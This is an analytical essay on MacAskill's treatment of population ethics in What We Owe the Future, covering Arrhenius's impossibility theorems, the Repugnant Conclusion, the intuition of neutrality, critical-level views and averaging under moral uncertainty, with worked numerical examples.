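# William MacAskill's use of population ethics impossibility theorems to argue for longtermism

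## What do the impossibility theorems prove, and why do they matter to longtermism?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will be born, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. William MacAskill devotes chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to it. The book argues for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill writes that population ethics is crucial to that argument because it "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Schliesser, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, 2023).

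The *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* give a cautious estimate of the future that would not happen if everyone alive died painlessly tonight. If a population a tenth the size of today's lasted a million years, its members would live 775 trillion years in total, compared with the 3.7 trillion that humans have lived so far. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing, so the loss includes all 775 trillion years, provided they would have been good on balance. According to the intuition of neutrality, creating a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, so none of those years counts as a loss. Only the people now alive lose anything, and if eight billion of them lose forty years each, the total is 320 billion years. The loss on the total view is more than two thousand times larger.

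Schliesser objects that people can value the survival of civilisation for other ends, such as leisure or the arts and sciences, without any population ethics built on wellbeing. The objection is fair, but MacAskill's case depends on how large the loss would be, and to measure it he needs some way of valuing lives that never begin. Policies that leave the number of people unchanged raise a similar problem because they still change who is born, so a longtermist can rarely compare the same people in two outcomes. Both problems can be addressed with a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist.

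### The theories and their unwelcome conclusions

All the theories need a zero point for welfare, or wellbeing. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls a life neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. A hedonist would put a life without pleasure or pain at zero. Lives above zero are good for the people who live them, and lives below zero are bad for them. Here, +100 stands for an excellent life, +1 for a life barely worth living and −100 for a terrible one.

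The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and the average view ranks them by average wellbeing. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the critical-level view, on which adding a person improves an outcome only if that person's wellbeing is above a fixed critical level. The value of a population is then the sum of (*u* − *k*) over all its members, where *u* is a person's wellbeing and *k* is the critical level. If *k* is 10, a life at +5 contributes −5, although it is good for the person who lives it. People who share the intuition of neutrality usually reject all three views and hold the Asymmetry, which says that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy life is not in itself good.

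Derek Parfit posed the modern problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He saw that the total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion. His own wording, which Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö quote in *The repugnant conclusion* (2006), starts from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If ten billion people each have welfare of +100, their total is one trillion, which is half the total for two trillion people at +1. Parfit imagined lives barely worth living as ones in which the ecstasies only just outweigh the agonies, or in which there is nothing better to enjoy than potatoes and Muzak.

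Parfit also rejected the average view. If nearly everyone lives in torment at a welfare level of −100, having children who will suffer at −99 raises the average, and he thought it absurd to call that an improvement. He looked for a theory without such implications, which he called Theory X. He never found it but kept hoping that someone would, according to the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013).

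The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of excellent lives, a population of many terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better. The total view also implies this. Ten billion lives at −100 and three trillion at +1 have a total welfare of two trillion, twice that of Parfit's ten billion excellent lives at +100.

The Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add a larger number of people with good lives. If a hundred people are at +100, adding one person at −50 lowers the average to about 98.5, while adding a hundred people at +50 lowers it to 75, so on the average view it is better to add the one bad life. The critical-level view has a stronger version of this problem. Arrhenius shows that for any population in which everyone has a bad life, the view ranks as worse a large enough population in which everyone has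 a good life just below the critical level.

### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Theodore Sider had each tried to find a compromise between the total and average views. Ng gave each additional person less weight as the population grows. Arrhenius tests this idea on one person at +100, with each additional person counting nine-tenths as much as the one before. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so Ng's theory also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Sider's version gives the most weight to the best-off among the happy. It can therefore rank an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher total welfare, which is why Sider gave up the theory.

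These failures have a common cause. Arrhenius proved that any theory which ranks all possible populations by welfare alone, and which meets three modest conditions, must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The conditions are:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and every person in the first is better off than every person in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing population, then it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still.
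- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** There is some number of excellent lives such that adding them along with one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of people in all with lives barely worth living. Without this condition, a theory could let one person's mild misfortune outweigh any gain to any number of others.

The unwelcome conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average wellbeing.

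The proof takes a theory that meets the conditions and rejects all three conclusions, and shows that its rankings form a circle. Since the theory rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, there must be some number of excellent lives such that no population of lives barely worth living, however large, is better. Suppose that number is a million, and that a thousand excellent lives satisfy the priority condition. Arrhenius uses letters instead of these figures, but the construction is the same. The last three columns give the value of each outcome on the familiar views, with totals in millions.

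| Outcome | Who exists | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 101,001,000 people at +2 | 202.00 | 2.00 | −808.01 |
| Q | 1,001,000 at +100 and 100,000,000 at +1 | 200.10 | 1.98 | −809.91 |
| R | 1,001,000 at +100 and one at −1 | 100.10 | 99.9999 | 90.09 |
| S | 1,000,000 at +100 and 1,001 at +4 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 89.99 |
| T | 1,000,000 at +100 and 100,001,000 at +3 | 400.00 | 3.96 | −610.01 |

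- P is at least as good as Q. They are the same size, and P is perfectly equal with a higher average, so to rank it lower would be to accept the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.
- Q is at least as good as R. Both contain the same excellent lives. Q adds a hundred million good lives and R adds one bad one, so the opposite ranking would be the Sadistic Conclusion.
- R is at least as good as S, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.
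- S is at least as good as T. The million excellent lives on their own are at least as good as 101,001,000 people at +4, because the theory rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. That equal crowd is in turn at least as good as T, which is the same size, unequal and lower on average. So the million alone are at least as good as T. Now suppose S were worse than T. Then S would also be worse than the million alone, which means that adding 1,001 people at +4 was bad. By the Addition condition, adding a larger crowd at +3 is at least as bad, so S is at least as good as T after all.
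- T is better than P, by Dominance: the populations are equal in size, and everyone in T has at least +3 while everyone in P has +2.

P therefore has to be at least as good as T and also worse than T, which is impossible.

The table also shows which ranking in the circle each familiar view rejects. The total view puts T far above S, because it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view and the critical-level view both put R above Q, and so rank one slightly bad life above a hundred million lives barely worth living. A low critical level can have both problems. At 0.5 instead of 10, it would put T above S, as the total view does, and lives between 0 and 0.5 would still produce the Sadistic Conclusion in other cases.

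### The theorems of 2009 and 2011

A philosopher who simply accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, as Torbjörn Tännsjö does, has nothing to fear from that proof. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, therefore aimed at the Very Repugnant Conclusion instead, and Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, revised and expanded the result. No population axiology can meet all five of its conditions:

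- **Egalitarian Dominance** is the Dominance condition again, but only for cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority** requires that raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one person, at whatever level that person starts.
- **Non-Elitism** requires that a slight loss to one better-off person can be made up for by bringing enough worse-off people to the level just below that person's old one.
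- **Weak Non-Sadism** requires that some number of lives at some level of misery be so bad an addition that adding any number of good lives is never worse.
- **Weak Quality Addition** requires that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

Weak Quality Addition accounts for most of the change. It is slightly stronger than the requirement to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since it has to hold for any background population, but much weaker than the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can think an enormous number of modest lives better than a smaller number of splendid ones and still deny that modest lives can outweigh torture. The total view fails this condition, while the average and critical-level views fail Weak Non-Sadism instead.

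The later theorem also doesn't assume, as the 2000 proof did, that any two populations can be compared. Philosophers who believe that some populations are incomparable can still reject one of its conditions. Each condition requires one outcome to be better than, or at least as good as, another, and they can argue that the two are incomparable. Its proof does assume a scale of wellbeing on which neighbouring levels differ only slightly.

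Such a result proves only that the five conditions are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. It gives no reason to drop one rather than another, and it doesn't show that they are equally hard to give up. Arrhenius draws the broader conclusion that if our considered moral beliefs contradict one another, it seems that no moral theory can be justified. To reach that conclusion from the theorem, he needs the further premise that each condition is a considered belief we cannot comfortably give up. *Repugnant Conclusion* lists three responses to the theorems: giving up a condition, becoming a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explaining the results away.

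Simon Knutsson does not accept that population ethics lacks a satisfactory theory. Some people think that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering and that a satisfactory theory must allow for this, and he cites Arrhenius's theorems as an example of this thinking. Someone who denies that happiness can counterbalance suffering in this way can reject the priority condition without seeing that as a loss. The claim that "every view has costs" therefore depends on a set of intuitions as well as the theorem, and it is only as strong as those intuitions.

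Another way out is to deny that "better than" is transitive. On this view, one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested something like this. Arrhenius answers that he can rebuild the theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that this leads to a situation where every available action is wrong.

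### What chapter 8 cites

MacAskill's reference to this work, note 28 to chapter 8 in the *End Notes*, reads only "Arrhenius 2000". It falls between the notes on the Repugnant Conclusion and those on critical-level views. The bibliography of *What We Owe the Future* identifies the work as Arrhenius's doctoral thesis at Uppsala, *Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory*, not the journal article of the same year. The thesis contains several theorems, all of which include a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The notes to chapter 8 do not mention the theorems of 2009 and 2011.

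MacAskill leans towards the total view, whose defenders can reconcile it with the theorems he cites by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. For the later theorems, they must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

In the text of the chapter, MacAskill works through a simpler, three-premise argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that goes back to Parfit and that the philosopher Michael Huemer later tightened. One premise concerns the value of adding people with good lives, and many philosophers reject premises of that kind to avoid the conclusion. In 2000, Arrhenius left any such principle out of his conditions so that his theorem would still apply to their views. Finding a flaw in MacAskill's short argument therefore doesn't answer the theorems, which are what support his claim about every theory.

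MacAskill opens the chapter with Parfit, then argues against the intuition of neutrality, using the fact that tiny changes in behaviour alter who gets conceived and an argument from the philosopher John Broome. He then considers the average, total and critical-level views, finds unwelcome implications in each and leans towards the total view. Because he is unsure which theory is true, he asks how to act under moral uncertainty and settles on a "low but positive critical level" as a hedge between theories. He ends by discussing the decision to have children and the size of future civilisation, and concludes that if future people will be sufficiently well off, we should hope for a great many of them.

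## Is MacAskill right to reject the view that creating happy people is neutral?

MacAskill refutes the claim that creating a happy person is exactly as good as creating no one, but he is wrong about the looser version of the intuition of neutrality that its defenders now usually hold. On that version, neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good, and his arguments don't refute it. It has serious problems of its own, including that it doesn't rank a flourishing world above a dead one.

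The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the intuition in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, describe one argument for it. Suppose that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing is never better for a person than not existing. Then creating a happy person is better for nobody, so it isn't better. The Asymmetry also requires the premise that a miserable life can be worse for a person than never existing.

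### Happy lives and miserable lives

MacAskill begins by appealing to symmetry (p. 172). He asks why, if it is bad to create a life of suffering, it is not good to create a flourishing one. He thinks "any argument" for the first judgement supports the second just as well. He then imagines happy children growing up to live rewarding lives, and finds it quite intuitive that their existence makes the world at least a little better.

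Magnus Vinding, who defends an ethics focused on suffering, gives two arguments that support only the first claim. One is that suffering is a problem for whoever undergoes it, while missing pleasure is a problem only if somebody is deprived of it, and a person who never exists is deprived of nothing. The other draws on theories of wellbeing that treat happiness as the absence of cravings and frustrated preferences. On those theories nothing is better than untroubled contentment, so a new life can contain bad things but no good that outweighs them. Vinding adds that the example of the children is ambiguous because they already exist, and many people who hold the Asymmetry agree that it is better for existing children to go on living happily.

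These arguments show that MacAskill's claim about "any argument" is too strong. They don't establish the Asymmetry, because anyone who values pleasure for its own sake will reject their premises. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises a hard case for theories that count only preferences: a child who is temporarily too depressed to want anything but has a happy future ahead. The child's death seems bad even though it would frustrate no present preference. One reply is that a child who had really lost every preference would no longer be the same person. Chappell answers that memory and character would still connect the child before and after the loss.

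The Asymmetry also seems to favour human extinction. Some future people will almost certainly be miserable, and if creating happy people is neutral, their happiness does not offset that misery. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers have drawn this conclusion and others dispute it.

MacAskill supports the appeal to symmetry with a finding from the same study, which he reports correctly (p. 173). In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. They then rated the effect of adding one person at +100 or one at −100, where 1 meant much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better. The average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. These averages are about equally far from the midpoint, and the small difference in distance was not statistically significant. A second experiment,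 with 369 people, showed the same symmetry for an empty world and for a world of ten billion.

Vinding complains that MacAskill leaves out the results that point the other way. Caviola and colleagues also asked what share of a population had to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 76 percent, or three happy people for every unhappy one. Participants may simply have thought torture was more intense than love. When the researchers made the feelings mild and said they were equally intense, the average fell to about 62 percent, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51 percent.

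The most lopsided result comes from a pilot in which 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 to 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites this as evidence of a strong asymmetry in how people think about creating new worlds. The wording probably explains part of the high ratio, because Caviola and colleagues found in preliminary studies that people demand more happiness when they have to act than when they only judge an outcome.

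None of these ratios fits the strict form of the Asymmetry. If happy lives counted for nothing, no number of them could make up for ten miserable ones, yet half the people in the pilot thought that 1,000 or fewer would be enough. The results support the weaker view that suffering counts for more than happiness.

It is also doubtful that such answers deserve much weight. In another experiment, participants tended to prefer a world with a thousand people at welfare level −100 and another thousand at −90 to a world with only the thousand at −100. Parfit rejected the average view because it implies this preference. Caviola and colleagues themselves warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from lay intuitions.

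### Changing who is born

MacAskill next argues (p. 173) that the identity of future people is fragile. Any large policy affects when couples meet and conceive, and a child conceived at a different time is a different person. Suppose everyone in the distant future would live at +80 with a certain climate policy and at +20 without it. After enough time, the two futures contain entirely different people. If creating each of them is neutral, then neither future is better, and the policy achieves nothing for the long term. MacAskill thinks we should reject neutrality rather than accept this.

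In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of the book, Wolfendale answers that we can have obligations to whoever comes after us, as well as to particular individuals. A duty to preserve the environment for future generations is real even though our choices determine who will belong to them. Katie Steele (2022) makes a similar point about value in *Neutrality about creating good lives*. Someone who believes in neutrality can use the total view to compare populations of the same size, which makes the future at +80 better, and apply neutrality only when the number of people changes.

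This reply answers MacAskill, but anyone who accepts it must give up the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better *for someone*, which was a main reason for believing in neutrality. Defenders of neutrality then need another reason, and Johann Frick offers one. He argues that our reasons to make people well off are conditional on those people existing, so they give us no reason to create anyone.

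The fragility of identity, which gives rise to the non-identity problem, also causes trouble for longtermism. Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects to MacAskill's premise that we can make the lives of future people go better. Plant argues that if a policy means Bob will exist instead of Angela, it improves nobody's life, because Angela never exists and existing is not better for Bob than not existing. MacAskill can reply that Bob's happier life is better for the world, or he can borrow Wolfendale's reply and take "future people" to mean whoever turns out to exist.

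### The child with migraines

The argument that MacAskill takes from Broome (pp. 176–177) doesn't depend on a person-affecting view. A woman has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements and waits, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. She could also have no child.

1. Having the child with migraines is neither better nor worse than having no child, according to the intuition of neutrality.
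2. Having the healthy child is better than having the child with migraines.
3. So having the healthy child is better than having no child, which contradicts neutrality.

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of the book for the *Boston Review*, Kieran Setiya argues that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on contentious claims in population ethics. According to Wolfendale, Setiya replies to MacAskill's argument against neutrality by denying that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", since two options can instead be on a par.

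Someone choosing between life as a philosopher and life as a poet may think that neither is better. For most people, a small pay rise for philosophers wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two lives were exactly equal. The better-paid philosopher's life is better than the worse-paid one, but both are on a par with the poet's. In the same way, having a healthy child can be better than having a child with migraines while both are on a par with having no child, so the third step doesn't follow.

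The reply succeeds. A critic objected that Setiya's view violates transitivity. Chappell, who rejects neutrality, defended Setiya on the grounds that philosophers such as Ruth Chang, who developed the idea of parity, never meant parity to be transitive. According to Steele, Broome himself takes neutrality to mean that the outcomes are incommensurate in value, not equal. The survey cannot settle the matter, because the midpoint of its scale was "equally good" and participants could not answer "on a par". Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this.

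A reader of the blogger Scott Alexander proposed another solution, in which the value of having no child depends on the other options. Having no child is as good as having the child who would have the best life, as long as that life would not be bad, and better than having any child whose life would be bad. If the couple could only have the child with migraines, they may choose either to have that child or to have none. If they could also have a healthy child, having the healthy child and having no child are equally good, and having the child with migraines is worse than both.

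The reader compared this to choosing between a computer game and a museum. Winning and losing the game may both seem about as good as the museum, even though winning is better than losing. Alexander replied that if losing really were exactly as good as the museum, winning would have to be better than the museum. He said it seems otherwise only because he is bad at judging such small differences.

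A drawback of the rule is that whether the child with migraines is worse than no child depends on whether the couple could have had a different child. That is more plausible as a rule about what to choose than as a ranking of outcomes. It may also describe how people judge such cases. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers expresses only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality, and he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

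Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, a thread about these two pages of the book, states the rule as a conditional obligation. The couple may choose whether to have a child, but if they have one, they ought to avoid the migraines. Wolfendale objects that MacAskill considers only rankings of outcomes, which cannot express this kind of obligation.

This is a convincing account of what the couple should do, but it leaves open how bad it would be if there were no future people, which is what MacAskill wants to measure. Moving from value to obligation may not avoid the impossibility theorems either, since Arrhenius can restate them in terms of what a person ought to choose.

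### What neutrality costs

Broome's main objection to neutrality is that it is "greedy", meaning that extra lives that are supposed to count for nothing can cancel out real harms and benefits. Steele illustrates this with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's example of four small populations. The numbers are welfare levels.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
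| D | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

E is D with one extra good life, so D and E are on a par. F is better than E, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and perfect equality. So F is not worse than D, since otherwise E, which is worse than F, would be worse than D too. But the second person has one less unit of welfare in F than in D, and the only other change is a new life that was meant to be neutral.

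Benefits can likewise fail to make an outcome better. F and G are on a par, and F is better than E, so E is not better than G. Yet the second person is better off in E than in G, and the third has a life worth living in E.

Broome applied this to climate change. Global warming will probably greatly affect population size, and if that effect is neutral, he expected it to swallow up the harm, so we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Steele thinks that Broome assumes a thoroughly person-affecting version of neutrality, and that the problem is smaller if we use the total view to compare populations of the same size.

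Setiya's own example shows a problem with neutrality. He compares world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity and human extinction, and thinks many people would see a greater gap between the first two than between the last two. Steele grants that neutrality removes the enormous gap that longtermists see between the last two. But neutrality also makes world peace and extinction incommensurable, which implies that peace is not better than extinction.

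To see why, imagine a future in which everyone now alive dies, as in extinction, but as many new people are born as under world peace, with lives so good that total welfare is higher than under peace. This future is on a par with extinction, because it only adds neutral lives, and it is better than world peace. So world peace cannot be better than extinction. The argument assumes the total view for populations of the same size and no upper limit on how good a neutral life can be. A defender of neutrality could reject either assumption.

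Chappell objects to the neutrality view without using a formal argument. He argues that if creating happy people is neutral, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than that of a lifeless rock. It would also follow that a good enough party for people alive now could make up for the loss of every later generation. People who would be at the party can see the problem by imagining that Cleopatra had made the same choice two thousand years ago, in which case they would never have been born.

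Neutrality also helps less with the Repugnant Conclusion than its supporters might hope. It doesn't imply that a vast population of barely good lives is better than utopia, but it doesn't imply that utopia is better either. Chappell wants a theory on which utopia is better than both the vast population and the rock. The total view implies only that utopia is better than the rock, and neutrality implies neither claim.

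He adds that nobody is neutral about extra time in their own life. If we were, we would think an early death harmless, even if the lost years would have been wonderful. Defenders of neutrality can answer that a person who dies early is deprived of those years, while a person who never exists is not.

One of Chappell's critics argued that the Cleopatra example is misleading because the people imagining it already exist, so they think of themselves as losing something. People can love their lives, the critic said, and still not mind if an earlier generation had chosen to be the last. The critic also pointed out that neutrality doesn't recommend extinction in the actual world, since much of what people do in art, science and politics would lose its meaning if civilisation were about to end. Chappell replied that what matters is that people are glad to have come into existence.

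Another critic objected that if happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, enough blissful lives could justify any amount of extreme suffering in the future. Chappell called this a deep disagreement about values. He strongly rejects the view that a small proportion of very unhappy lives could make an otherwise wonderful world regrettable.

Chappell also offers an explanation of why neutrality appeals to people. On his account, we have reasons to help existing people for their own sake, as well as a general reason to want a better world, but only the general reason applies to creating someone new. That would explain why existing people seem to come first, without implying that new happy lives count for nothing. By his own principle that one unwelcome implication cannot refute a view, the lifeless rock does not refute neutrality, but it does show that anyone who adopts neutrality to avoid the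 total view's unwelcome implications must accept a serious one in their place.

### Which longtermist aims survive

Plant argues that the dispute over neutrality bears on the first premise of MacAskill's book, that future people count. MacAskill defends this premise by comparing distance in time to distance in space. But people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on our choices. Plant asks whether we can harm James Bond, though he admits that the parallel is imperfect because Bond is fictional. He agrees that someone who will definitely exist counts as much as someone alive today. But he thinks MacAskill needs the premise that hypothetical people count, which readers may not accept as easily.

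The difference matters most for extinction. Setiya considers a choice between saving a million lives today and reducing the risk of premature extinction by one in a million. If eight trillion future people count, reducing the risk is worth eight million lives in expectation, so it is much the better choice. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it is worth 8,000 lives, and saving the million is 125 times better.

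Efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would still be worthwhile under neutrality, because such disasters would kill people who already exist. Setiya himself thinks we may be doing much less than we should about them. But the trillions of people who would never exist as a result of such a disaster would no longer add to the case for preventing it. MacAskill's case for settling space would also lose most of its force, so far as it rests on the value of creating more happy people.

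Neutrality does less to weaken aims that concern the quality of future lives. If there are going to be people in a thousand years, it matters whether they live under a stable totalitarian government or in a ruined climate, and better institutions now could help them. The Asymmetry makes some of these aims even more urgent, because it gives full weight to preventing terrible lives and none to creating good ones. All of this assumes a version of neutrality on which one future can be better than another when they contain different people. Even then, Broome's objection applies to any policy that also changes how many people will exist, as most policies with effects over centuries will.

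## How does MacAskill get from the costs of every view to a low critical level?

MacAskill reaches a low critical level by averaging across theories. He finds the total view the least bad of the theories he considers, but he isn't certain of it, so he gives others some weight. A weighted average of the total view and a critical-level view behaves like a critical-level view with a lower level than the original. The arithmetic is sound, but whether the resulting level is low depends on how likely someone thinks each theory is. The calculation he relies on also omits the theories that could change the answer most.

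### The average and critical-level views

The case against the average view is Parfit's point about adding people to hell. In Alexander's version from *Book Review*, five billion people at −90 join five billion at −100 and raise the average to −95. One of Alexander's readers accepted that this is an improvement if hell is all there is to begin with. Alexander replied that he had never heard of anyone else with that intuition, though participants in the survey by Caviola and colleagues tended to share it.

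The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom it doesn't affect. Adding a person at wellbeing *w* to *N* people whose average is *a* changes the average by (*w* − *a*)/(*N* + 1). Adding a child with wellbeing +50 therefore improves the world if everyone else who ever lives averages +40, and makes it worse if they average +60. When *N* is very large, the average view ranks small additions almost exactly as a critical-level view with critical level *a* would. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* extends this kind of result to a wide range of theories and argues that real background populations may be large enough for it to matter in practice.

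MacAskill objects that the critical-level view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion (p. 185). With a critical level of 10, adding 100 people at +5 counts as 100 × (5 − 10) = −500, while adding one person at −100 counts as −100 − 10 = −110. The view therefore implies that adding one person in torment is better than adding a hundred people who are glad to be alive. The same result follows with as few as 23 people at +5.

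*Ethics for Inhumans*, a review in Mises Wire, replies that we shouldn't compare populations below the critical level, so the Sadistic Conclusion never arises. Taken literally, this rule would also stop us from saying that a million people at +9 are a better population than a million people at −100. That implication is harder to believe than the Sadistic Conclusion.

### Three premises for the Repugnant Conclusion

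MacAskill doesn't accept the Repugnant Conclusion only because the alternatives look bad. He also argues for it from three premises, which *What is your confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a survey for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out under the names he gives them:

- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone in a population better off while also adding people with positive wellbeing makes the world better.
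- **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** If two populations are the same size, and one has higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality, that one is better.
- **Transitivity.** If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Michael Huemer had used the first two premises in 2008. *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* quotes his version, in which dominance addition appears as the "Benign Addition Principle". Huemer's egalitarian premise applies to any population with a more equal distribution, while MacAskill's applies only to a perfectly equal one, so MacAskill assumes slightly less.

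The book starts with ten billion people in bliss, moves to twenty billion who are all equally well off at a somewhat lower level, and repeats the move until a vast population has lives barely worth living. The same argument can reach a low level in one round. Totals and critical-level values in this example are in millions.

| World | Who exists | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
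| A | 1 million people at +100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A+ | 1 million at +101 and 100 million at +1 | 201 | 1.99 | −809 |
| Z | 101 million at +3 | 303 | 3 | −707 |

A+ is better than A by dominance addition, and Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, so Z is better than A by transitivity. By adding more people with lower wellbeing, we can bring everyone in Z as close to zero wellbeing as we like.

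Dominance addition is hard to deny because nobody in A+ has grounds for complaint. The original million are better off than in A, and the other hundred million have lives worth living. As the table shows, the average and critical-level views both conflict with dominance addition. So does the version of neutrality on which adding lives is on a par with not adding them, because the added people can cancel out the million's gain, which is the "greediness" that Broome objected to.

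A commenter on the survey proposed a subtler way to deny it. On this proposal, A+ is better than A if those are the only options, but worse if Z is also available, because the hundred million could then have had more than +1 and so are owed more. The ranking of two worlds then depends on whether a third was possible, as with the similar rule about the child with migraines.

The step from A+ to Z takes 98 units from each of a million people and gives two units to each of a hundred million. The same commenter doubted that tiny gains to many people can outweigh such large losses to a few. The reply broke the change into small steps. It seems right to lower one person from +1,000 to +999 if that raises a thousand people from 0 to +1. If we repeat this a thousand times, with a different thousand people gaining each time, the happy person ends up at 0 and a million people are at +1. Anyone who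 objects to the result has to say which of the thousand steps was wrong.

One could also say that an excellent life is infinitely better than a barely good one. Then A+ has more total wellbeing than Z, so the second premise doesn't apply. The drawback is that no number of moderately good lives could be worth one excellent life.

Alexander, who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion, still defends the equalising step. He argues that it takes nothing from the fortunate million, because we are choosing which world should exist and nobody yet owns anything in either. He adds that if we had thought of the equal world first, few of us would want to make some people, picked at random, better off by lowering average welfare.

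Many person-affecting views give up transitivity. *Repugnance and replacement* compares the worlds in pairs, counting only the interests of people who exist in both. A+ is better than A, because the original million gain. Z is better than A+, because the two contain the same people and Z has more wellbeing, more equally shared. But A is better than Z, because the original million fall from +100 to +3 and nobody else counts. Someone with these preferences would pay a little to move from A to A+, again to move to Z, and again to return to A.

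The total view implies all three premises, so anyone who rejects one of them must reject the total view. But someone can reject the total view and still accept all three premises. The premises don't cover lives with negative wellbeing, and they don't imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

MacAskill calls the premises "close to indisputable" (p. 181). Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects that their plausibility is what makes the argument a paradox, so it can't be a reason to accept the conclusion. This objection is too strong, because plausible premises always give some reason to accept what follows from them. But Hyde is right that the premises don't compel someone to accept the conclusion if they find it even less plausible than the denial of a premise.

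### From inclination to hedge

MacAskill says he inclines towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and he was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that a theory shouldn't be rejected just because it implies this conclusion. But he thinks no view in population ethics deserves extreme confidence (p. 186), so he treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, he multiplies its value on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results.

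Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in the total view and 40 percent in a view with a critical level of 10. The expected value of adding a person at wellbeing *w* is 0.6*w* + 0.4(*w* − 10) = *w* − 4. Someone with these credences should act as though the critical level were 4. They should regard a new life at +5 as slightly good and one at +3 as slightly bad, although they think it more likely than not that both are good.

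MacAskill then extends the method to other theories by citing his colleagues (p. 187). In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord argue for averaging across theories rather than following the one that seems most likely. If there are many theories and the most likely has only 10 percent credence, following it could mean choosing an option that one is 90 percent sure is much worse.

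The difficulty is that theories don't share a common unit of value. Greaves and Ord compare four people at +50 with sixteen people at +25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. With equal credence in both views, its expected value is higher by 87.5. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would leave that view's rankings unchanged and give the smaller population the higher expected value.

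Greaves and Ord describe several ways to fix the scale. We can find something two theories agree on, such as the value of a benefit to an existing person, and use it as the shared unit. We can stretch or shrink each theory's values so that, in some sense, all theories have equal influence. Or we can suppose that moral theories already assign values on one universal scale, and that a person can be unsure which version of a theory is true. Greaves and Ord don't choose between these, but they must assume that some such comparison is possible.

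The figure of 4 also depends on this. It holds only if one unit of wellbeing is equally valuable on both theories, which is a natural assumption because they disagree only about where to put the zero. If each unit counted for twice as much on the critical-level view, the break-even point would rise to about 5.7.

### Why large populations favour some theories

Greaves and Ord show that with enough people at stake, the total view outweighs most of its rivals even if we think it very unlikely to be true. Suppose we can add someone at +20 to a population of *N* people who average +50. On the total view, this is always a gain of 20. On the average view, it is a loss of 30/(*N* + 1), which shrinks as the population grows. If we have 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the average view, and compare these gains and losses directly, adding the person becomes the better option once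 there are about 150 people.

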